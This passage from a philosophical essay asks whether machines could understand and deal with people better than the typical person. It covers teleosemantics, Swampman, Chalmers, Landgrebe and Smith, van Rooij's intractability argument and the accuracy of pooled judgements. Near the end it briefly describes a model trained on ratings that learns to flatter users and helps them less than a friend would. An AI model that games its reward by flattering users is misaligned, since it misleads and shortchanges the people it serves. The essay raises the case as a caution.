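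Heyes argues that children learn to read minds in much the same way, from adults who talk to them about what people think and want. In her view, we inherit an interest in faces and voices and a powerful general ability to learn, but not the idea that other people have beliefs.

A study from Nicaragua gives her some support. Deaf people there began creating a new sign language in the late 1970s. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas found that the first signers, who had few signs for mental states, did worse on false-belief tasks than younger people who had learned a richer version of the language. When the researchers returned about two years later, the older signers had learned more of these signs and did better on the tasks. The study was small, but we would expect this result if talking about minds helps people understand them.

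Infants provide the best-known evidence against Heyes's view. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that fifteen-month-old babies looked longer when a woman reached for a toy where it really was, even though she hadn't seen it move there. The babies seemed to expect her to act on her false belief, and at that age they can't have learned much from conversations about beliefs. Heyes replies that they may have been reacting to something simpler, such as an unfamiliar combination of person, object and place. Other researchers have had trouble repeating some of the infant studies.

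Critics also point to autism, which has a strong genetic component and often involves difficulty with theory-of-mind tasks. Heyes and Frith answer that dyslexia also runs in families, although reading is cultural. Genes can affect how easily someone learns a skill without encoding the skill itself.

People everywhere seem to read minds, while many societies have had no writing. This objection to the view that mind reading is learned, as literacy is, is harder to answer. A universal skill can still be learned, as cooking probably is. But when children in every society acquire a skill without lessons, some inherited preparation for it seems likely. Mind reading is probably partly inherited and partly learned, in proportions nobody yet knows.

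Even a mixture weakens premise 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that defenders of teleosemantics usually let learning and cultural selection create functions alongside natural selection. If children get part of their understanding of people from what earlier generations worked out and passed on, they resemble language models, which get theirs from what earlier people wrote. But a baby is born with a great deal that evolution has prepared, while a language model starts from random parameters and needs far more words than any child hears.

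### Swampman

In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson described a case that challenges premise 2. In the usual version, lightning strikes a swamp and molecules happen to form an exact replica of Davidson, called Swampman. Swampman walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and asks after someone's sick mother, and nobody notices anything odd. But he has no history, so if premises 1 and 2 are true, his heart isn't for pumping and his question isn't about anyone's mother.

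Many people find this impossible to believe. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of the author's colleagues, who were otherwise sympathetic to explaining the mind scientifically. The Swampman case was the most important reason they gave for rejecting teleosemantics.

Millikan accepts the conclusion and compares Swampman to fool's gold. Something can have all the signs by which we recognise gold without being gold. In the real world, she says, anything as complicated as a human body has the right sort of history, so we can safely infer purposes from appearances. It doesn't follow that appearances give a thing its purpose.

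Dretske adds a case in which a storm in a junkyard accidentally produces a duplicate of his old car. The duplicate is perfect except that the needle on its "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the amount of fuel. Nobody made the needle to measure anything, so it isn't failing to do its job, even though our first reaction is to say the gauge is broken. Our first reaction to Swampman could be wrong too.

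Swampman also raises a problem that the car doesn't. His brain is exactly like Davidson's, so many philosophers would expect him to be conscious from the first moment. If he has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that he is seeing something red, and that already looks like a state that is about something. Dretske's theory avoids this problem by implying that Swampman isn't conscious at all, which is even harder to accept.

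Others look for a compromise. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, argues that Swampman's states *come* to have meaning, but still requires that their continued presence have a cause that gives them a function. An online post, *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, drops the need for an actual history and would count Swampman's thoughts as meaningful because we can best understand them as if something had optimised them to match the world.

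Swampman is less like a machine than he first appears. By Millikan's definition, he lacks functions only because nothing copied or made him. The duplicate nurse from the beginning of this discussion came from a laboratory that copied a real nurse, probably because of what she could do. The duplicate's heart and brain would therefore inherit the functions of the original's. A copied language model would inherit functions from its original in the same way.

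All sides also agree that Swampman could comfort Davidson's friend as well as Davidson could, but they disagree about whether Swampman would be thinking of her while doing so.

### The genetic fallacy

A simpler objection is that the argument commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging something by where it came from rather than by what it is like. A chemist's theory isn't false just because it came to him in a dream. Similarly, the fact that a company built a chatbot to make money is no evidence that it can't help the bereaved.

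The defender can answer that some facts depend on history. A perfect forgery of a £20 note isn't worth £20, and a stranger who looks exactly like your sister isn't your sister. If meaning also depends on history, it is no fallacy to mention a machine's origins when asking what its states are about. This answer is fair, but it covers only meaning. What a thing can do depends on how it is built, so a fake antique ladder will hold your weight as well as a real one of the same construction.

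*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) rejects the historical view of meaning as well. It defines intentionality as having a finite structure, whether in a brain or a chip, that produces correct and independent answers across some range of questions. It therefore does not distinguish original from derived meaning, and it treats how the structure arose as a separate matter. Searle would say that this defines his question away. Accepting the definition would settle the dispute, but the paper gives someone who shares his doubts little reason to accept it.

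### One network with three histories

An invented example shows what is left for a mind's origin to explain. A tiny network decides whether to ask a friend "Are you sure?" Its first input is 1 if the friend says she is fine and 0 if she doesn't. Its second input is 1 if her voice is flat and 0 if it is lively. The network multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and asks the question if the total is at least 1.5. It should ask only when she says she is fine in a flat voice.

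- An engineer thinks about the problem and sets both weights to 1.
- A training program starts with both weights at 0. Given the case in which the network should ask, it gets a total of 0 and stays silent. To correct the mistake, the program adds each input to its weight, which makes both weights 1. The network now gets all four cases right.
- An evolutionary program also starts from 0 and 0. It makes random variants by changing each weight by −1, 0 or 1, and keeps the one that makes the fewest mistakes. Only the variant with weights of 1 and 1 gets all four cases right, so that one survives.

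The three networks are now identical, so they respond the same way even in cases nobody has tried, and nobody could tell them apart through conversation. If the friend says she is fine and her voice is only partly flat, with a value of 0.6, the total is 1.6 and all three ask. At 0.4, the total is 1.4 and all three stay silent.

Even if a trained network, an evolved one and one designed by an engineer all ask a friend the same question at the same moment, their states may differ in meaning. Suppose the trained network learned from people's later reports of whether they had been upset, while the evolved one was selected for how long people kept talking. On an etiological theory, which bases a state's meaning on its history, the first network's signal is about being upset, the second's is about being willing to talk, and the third's means whatever the engineer intended. Someone who rejects such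 theories will say that all three signals mean the same thing or that none of them means anything.

Anyone can work out what a network with two weights will do, but nobody can do this for a model with a trillion parameters, so the larger model's history is useful evidence. For example, if people's willingness to talk shaped a model, testers should check how it responds to a user who would be better off going to bed. Thompson's chips would have passed every test in a room at the right temperature, but knowing that they evolved in one room was a good reason to test them in another. *Can neuroscientists ask the wrong questions?* argues that scientists who compare trained networks with brains should likewise consider how each came about.

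The same goes for people. Someone who learned to read faces in one small town may misjudge visitors from abroad, so an employer would be wise to check how well she reads them before putting her on the front desk of an international hotel. If she then deals well with hundreds of foreign guests, the employer has no reason to keep worrying about where she learned.

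## General arguments for and against machines exceeding the typical person

It is not clear that a machine's material, origin or lack of life must make it worse than most adults at dealing with people. Some writers have argued the question more generally, based on what a physical system can do or what a computer can learn.

### The case for possibility

The argument that machines can exceed the typical person goes like this:

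1. Some people deal with others much better than the typical person does.
2. Their ability is the work of a physical process, mostly in their brains.
3. An engineered process can match what that physical process does.
4. Engineers can then give the machine more memory, speed and breadth than any person has.
5. So a machine can deal with people better than the typical person does.

The conclusion follows from the first three premises alone. A gifted mediator exceeds the typical person in social understanding, so a machine that only matched her would too. It would need the extra memory and speed only to exceed the mediator as well.

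Premise 1 is hard to deny, because about half of all adults are above the median by definition. As for the other premises, *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) defends a similar argument about intelligence in general. Chalmers points out that every organ of the body seems to be a machine, in the sense that its parts affect one another according to laws, and he sees no reason to exempt the brain. Someone could object that a non-physical mind controls the brain. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness isn't physical, but he finds little evidence that anything non-physical controls behaviour in a way that machines couldn't copy, though he says the matter isn't entirely settled.

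Chalmers gives two main reasons for something like premise 3. The first is that engineers could emulate a brain by simulating its internal processes in enough detail to roughly reproduce its behaviour. An emulation of the mediator's brain should give much the same advice as she does. He judges intelligence here by behaviour alone, so Searle could accept the conclusion and still deny that the emulation understands anyone. The second reason is that evolution has already produced human intelligence without foresight.

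Neither reason is evidence of how soon machines will exceed the typical person. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, although he thought it more likely than not before 2100. One of the possible routes he listed was machine learning, which led to language models.

Premise 4 depends on the method used to build the machine. Making an emulation of the mediator more accurate would only make it more like her, although it could run on faster hardware. Learning is easier to extend, because developers can improve the learning procedure or run it for longer. An opponent might say that nothing can be more intelligent than human beings. Chalmers finds this implausible, and even if it were true of the most intelligent people, it couldn't be true of the typical person, whom many others already exceed.

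More intelligence might not bring more social ability. Chalmers warns that abilities which go together in people may not go together in machines, and that a growing ability to design machines needn't bring wisdom or happiness. But he also notes that a system can lack an ability and still design another system that has it. A tactless program could design a tactful one, much as a bad violinist can make a good violin.

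### What evolution's success shows

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, examine how much engineers can infer from the fact that evolution produced human intelligence. Even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the inhabitants of that planet would find that evolution had produced them. Our existence therefore shows that human intelligence is possible, but not that it is easy to produce.

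How much more we can infer depends on an unresolved dispute about probability. According to the self-indication assumption, the fact that you exist favours theories on which many observers exist. This strongly supports the view that intelligence evolves easily, since there would then be far more observers. According to the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were randomly chosen from all observers. Every observer finds that intelligence evolved on their planet, whether that was easy or hard, so anyone who uses only this assumption needs other evidence to judge how easily intelligence evolves.

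Some of that evidence comes from abilities that evolved more than once. Crows deceive one another to protect their hidden food, and elephants show signs of empathy. We last shared an ancestor with crows about 300 million years ago and with elephants about 100 million years ago. So evolution probably didn't need extraordinary luck to produce some social intelligence. But Shulman and Bostrom warn that animal brains may use methods that don't scale up to human ability. The common ancestors also already had nervous systems, so any lucky accident before then would have benefited all their descendants.

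If a model that Shulman and Bostrom discuss is right, the difference between a chimpanzee's social ability and ours doesn't depend on a long run of lucky accidents. In the model, intelligence requires several "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. On planets where all the steps happen in time, they tend to be spread out, so the model implies that at most one occurred in the six million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees.

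Repeating evolution on a computer would take an enormous amount of computation. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating a billion years of nervous system evolution in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second. The most powerful supercomputer when they wrote could do about 10¹⁶. Engineers could greatly reduce the computation needed by selecting only for intelligence, but nobody knows by how much.

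Developers of language models haven't had to repeat evolution, because their models learn from text written by people who had already evolved. Similarly, a student can learn in a year some mathematics that took centuries to discover. Models have also outperformed expert humans at typed persuasion, which is more direct evidence for premise 3 than evolution can give. The evolutionary argument matters more for abilities that no machine has yet shown, such as keeping a family on speaking terms for thirty years.

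### Whether minds are too complex to model

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith are materialists, so they accept that the mediator's ability is the work of a physical process. They deny that engineers could ever match it. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out the argument of their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, which is roughly this:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
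2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software.
3. Nobody can model a complex system well enough to predict its behaviour.
4. So nobody can engineer human-level intelligence.

A complex system, in the sense used here, is one whose parts depend on one another and on their surroundings, and which keeps changing in ways that no fixed list of possible states can capture. Landgrebe and Smith think societies are complex in this sense as well as brains, so a machine would face the same problem in the people around it.

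Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate the argument using ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters, a gamble in which the average over all players is a poor guide to what will happen to one of them. Each round multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Across many players, the average holding grows by 5 per cent a round. But a player who starts with £100, wins once and loses once has £90, a loss of about 5 per cent a round.

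Machine learning depends on averages over past cases. Training tries to make this quantity small:

average error = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is one of n past situations, yᵢ is the right answer, f(xᵢ) is the model's answer and ℓ measures how wrong that answer was. A small average error reliably predicts accuracy on new cases only if they come from the same distribution as the old ones. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life keeps changing. For example, a model trained only on letters from the 1950s wouldn't be able to predict how someone feels when a boyfriend reads a text message and doesn't reply.

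This is a real weakness of machine learning, but a system can succeed without a guarantee of success. The boyfriend's grandmother has no guarantee either, and she may work out what the silence means from what she knows about unanswered letters. Landgrebe and Smith agree that people can respond suitably to new situations without preparation. They also think people are physical systems, so they have to accept that at least one kind of physical system can do this without a perfect model of the world.

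They go further and predict that models won't cope with token sequences absent from their training text. Taken literally, this is already false, because models cope with long conversations, almost all of which are new sequences. They may mean new *kinds* of situation, which makes the prediction more plausible, but someone would then need to test how new a situation must be before models do worse than people.

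Rapaport's main reply is that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that nobody *currently* knows how to model complex systems completely. Landgrebe and Smith give no proof about minds comparable to Turing's proof that no computer can solve some problems. They rely partly on physicists who doubted that the necessary mathematics would ever exist, and Rapaport answers that people before Newton and Leibniz couldn't have imagined calculus.

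He also questions whether machines need complete models. People get by with partial ones and would be overwhelmed if they tried to take in everything. A self-driving car doesn't need a mathematical proof of safety to be safer than a human driver. Human ability also varies widely, and a machine only has to fall within that range.

The same reply applies to emulation. Landgrebe and Smith say that simulating a brain exactly would require the starting state of about 10²⁶ particles, which nobody could measure. Chalmers requires only that the emulation behave roughly as the brain does, and a system that learned to mediate in some other way wouldn't have to copy a brain.

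In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) allow that machines can partially emulate the mind, as a weather forecast partially emulates the weather. This comparison helps their opponents, because a forecast predicts tomorrow's rain better than most people can by looking at the sky, even though it doesn't reproduce the storm. Forecasts are less accurate for more distant dates, and predictions about a marriage would be too. But forecasters start again each morning with new measurements, and someone in a conversation can likewise correct their view of the other person after every reply.

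In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) argued that no machine could fully master human dialogue, partly because dialogue varies too much for there ever to be enough training data. They wrote that nothing close to imitating it had yet been achieved. Models have since passed for human in fifteen-minute typed chats. This is far from full mastery, but it is more than the typical 2019 chatbot could do, and it counts against the strongest version of their argument.

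In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith respond to such progress by criticizing benchmarks, many of which may have appeared in models' training data. They concede that bad benchmarks don't prove their view. Their criticism applies less to the persuasion experiments, where people could raise points that no benchmark contained. If minds are too complex to model completely, machines may be unable to replicate a whole mind, but they could still exceed the median person at persuading, advising or negotiating.

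### Whether learning from human behaviour takes too long

Another argument is that even if a suitable program exists, nobody could find it by learning. Iris van Rooij and colleagues make this case in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They imagine an engineer who has perfect data on human behaviour and can use any learning method, existing or future. They claim to prove that even she faces an intractable problem, meaning that the computation needed quickly becomes infeasible as the problem gets larger.

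Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, sets out the problem formally. Ingenia draws examples from a distribution D, each pairing a situation s with a behaviour b. She has to find an algorithm A, no longer than a set limit, that satisfies this condition with a reasonable probability:

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε

B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of those that are human-like in situation s. If 10 of 100 possible replies to a piece of bad news are human-like, random guessing succeeds 10 per cent of the time. Ingenia's algorithm only has to beat that rate by a small margin, ε, which may shrink as the situations get longer, but not too fast.

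The proof links Ingenia's problem to one that computer scientists consider intractable. In that problem, you receive strings of 0s and 1s, each with a label of 0 or 1. Either some short program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and you have to say which. If Ingenia had a fast learning method, you could give it the strings as situations and the labels as behaviour. If it then produced a program that beat chance, you would know that some short program predicts every label. So a fast method for her problem would also solve the other one quickly, which almost nobody thinks is possible.

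Guerzhoy objects to treating the strings as if they were human behaviour. Ingenia's method only has to work on what people do, not on arbitrary strings, and human behaviour has a great deal of structure. People usually answer questions, for instance, and seldom laugh at funerals. The proof shows that no fast method can learn *every* distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently, but van Rooij and colleagues don't show that human behaviour is one of the distributions that are hard to learn.

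He supports this with a reductio. The mathematics stays the same if you replace human behaviour in the proof with the photographs in ImageNet, a collection of labelled images. The proof would then show that no machine can learn to classify those photographs, yet neural networks learned to do so years ago. It would also rule out learning the trivial task of telling dark images from bright ones.

The networks that first did well on ImageNet succeeded partly because of their inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others. Their design suited natural images. Neerlandistiek (2024) says the theorem holds without additional assumptions about the class of models, but practical learning depends on such assumptions. Nobody has proved that a bias suited to all human behaviour exists, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that one does.

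A defender could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can follow almost any procedure, so some of their behaviour must be as hard to learn as anything else. Guerzhoy replies that people can hold little in their heads, so they need pen and paper for long procedures, and data that included their notes might make their behaviour easier to learn. Neither a machine nor the typical person could learn to predict messages in an unbreakable code without the key, so this limit doesn't make the machine worse than the person.

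Unlike the argument from complexity, this argument would rule out much more than copying a whole mind if it succeeded. A machine that failed to meet its standard would do barely better than replying at random, and current models plainly do better than that in ordinary conversations. This doesn't refute the theorem, which concerns situations that grow longer without limit, but the typical person also handles only situations of limited length.

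According to MathPsych, van Rooij concludes that any AI systems built in the near future are "at best decoys". She is concerned with what psychologists can learn from them about the mind, but a system can be useful even if it is a poor model of human thought. If a system raises more money for a charity than its canvassers do, it has done better at that job, however poorly it models their thinking.

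### Embodiment and Gödel's theorem

The philosopher Robert Hanna argues that minds like ours can exist only in suitable living bodies. If he is right, no computer could have a human mind. To show that a computer couldn't comfort people better than the typical person does, he would also have to show that comforting them well requires such a mind. Otherwise his argument rules out only a full replica of the human mind and tasks that need a body, such as holding someone's hand.

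In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of rules strong enough to cover basic arithmetic leaves some true statement about whole numbers unproved. In what is known as the Gödel argument, J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a person can see that this statement is true, so no machine that follows such rules can equal a human mind. Roger Penrose later developed a related argument.

A common objection to Penrose's Gödel argument is that you can see the Gödel statement is true only if you know the rules are consistent. Nobody could easily know this about a set of rules as complicated as a human mind, and people's beliefs often contradict one another. Chalmers adds that Penrose still treats the brain as a physical mechanism that uses quantum processes no algorithm can capture. Engineers might therefore build a machine that used them too. Rapaport thinks that only a logical proof could show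 that some part of thinking can't be computed, and that no such proof has won general acceptance.

Even if Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem were right, it would show only that people can do some mathematics that a given machine can't. Most adults have never heard of the theorem but still know how to apologise, so ordinary social understanding doesn't depend on knowing it.

### Whether a model can exceed the people it learned from

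Language models learn from human writing, so they may seem unable to do better than the people who wrote it. On this view, the best possible prediction of what people would say would include their mistakes.

Even if a model could not surpass the people whose writing it learns from, it could still surpass the typical person. The training text includes the words of excellent negotiators and counsellors as well as average ones, and predicting what an excellent counsellor would write next requires more than average skill. The model's limit would therefore be somewhere near the skill of the best writers. A model can also combine knowledge that no single writer has, such as how a bereaved child may behave at school and which laws apply to her father's flat.

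Pooling shows how a system can exceed every one of its sources. Suppose three people each judge whether a friend's "I'm fine" is sincere. Each is right 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

If three judges each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78.4 per cent of the time. With five such judges, the figure rises to about 83.7 per cent. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out the principle in the eighteenth century.

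Training can have a similar effect, because a model that learns from thousands of people's judgements can learn what they agree on while their individual errors cancel out. This only works if the model gives the most common answer. If it gave each answer as often as people do, it would be right only 70 per cent of the time, like the average judge.

Pooling helps to find out whether the friend is sincere, a fact that doesn't depend on agreement. Majority answers have a different advantage on consensus-scored tests, where agreement helps to define the right answer.

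Pooling judgments works much less well when people share their errors. If all three judges have heard only the sister's side of a quarrel, they will probably all blame the brother. If each judge is right 70 per cent of the time and their answers are always identical, the majority is also right 70 per cent of the time. If they rely on the same source in half of all cases and judge independently in the rest, the majority is right 74.2 per cent of the time. Likewise, a thousand advice columns that repeat one another provide little more information than one.

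Pooling judgments can reduce accuracy. If three independent judges are each right only 40 per cent of the time, their majority is right 35.2 per cent of the time. Almost everyone asked to predict the results of Milgram's obedience experiment underestimated how many participants would obey, so combining their predictions would have produced the same mistake with more confidence. A model trained only on such predictions would probably repeat the mistake, although one also trained on Milgram's results might not.

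Training a model on outcomes can work better than copying people or pooling their choices, because it rewards what works rather than what people usually do. Suppose that people who have let a friend down send an explanation 80 per cent of the time and a plain apology 20 per cent of the time. Explanations repair the friendship in 30 per cent of cases, and plain apologies in 60 per cent. A model that copied people exactly would succeed 36 per cent of the time, and one that always chose the most common message would succeed 30 per cent of the time. A model trained on whether the friends made up could learn to send plain apologies and succeed 60 per cent of the time, even if no one had ever written that they work better.

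Machines can surpass people at some tasks without imitating them. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, without any human games, and beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Self-play suits Go because each game has a clear winner and a computer can play millions of them. Social understanding is harder to learn this way because a friendship may take months to recover after an apology, and nobody can go back and try a different apology. Developers could train a model on simulated friends, but it would learn what works on the simulation, even where the simulation is wrong about real people.

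Training also has to reward the right outcome. Landgrebe and Smith cite the popular form of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They apply it to benchmarks, but it applies equally to rewards. A model that learns to flatter users for high ratings may become better at pleasing people than those it learned from, but help users less than an average friend would.

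### Limits set by the other person

What an observer can find out about a person limits how well any machine, however good, can predict that person's reactions. Suppose a hundred colleagues are alike in everything an observer could find out about them, but sixty would welcome blunt advice and forty would resent it. No person or machine can expect to predict their reactions correctly more than 60 per cent of the time, and always predicting "welcome" achieves that. Someone who predicts "welcome" at random 60 per cent of the time, to match the proportions, is right only 52 per cent of the time.

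A machine could therefore beat that person by eight points at most. If the typical person already makes the best guess every time, the machine can't beat him. Unpredictability can make the gap between a good judge and an average one quite small, but it doesn't favour people over machines.

Landgrebe and Smith argued in 2019 that what speakers leave implicit in a dialogue can't be fully worked out from what they say. This affects human listeners too, but they often have other information. A husband may know that his wife's "do what you like" refers to a holiday eleven years ago. A machine that sees only the words could find this out only by asking, and the same is true of a stranger who shares no past with the couple.

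Asking people about themselves may not give a machine the information it needs, because people choose whom to tell. A patient might admit to a machine that she has stopped taking her tablets, because she expects it not to judge her, but tell only her sister why. The machine then has less information than the sister, however well it reasons. In other cases it might have more than any friend. This limit therefore depends on whom people trust, which can change even if the machine's ability does not.

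People can change their behavior when they know it is being predicted. If a buyer learns that the seller's software predicts he will raise his offer on the third day, he can wait until the fourth. The software could account for this, but he could then change his plan again. The more such systems become known for accurate predictions, the more reason people have to hide their intentions or act out of character.

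Finally, people can refuse to be persuaded. Even in the persuasion experiments, about half of those who had opposed a policy still didn't support it after talking to an AI. If a woman has decided never to speak to her brother again, the best possible letter may be no more likely to change her mind than a clumsy one.
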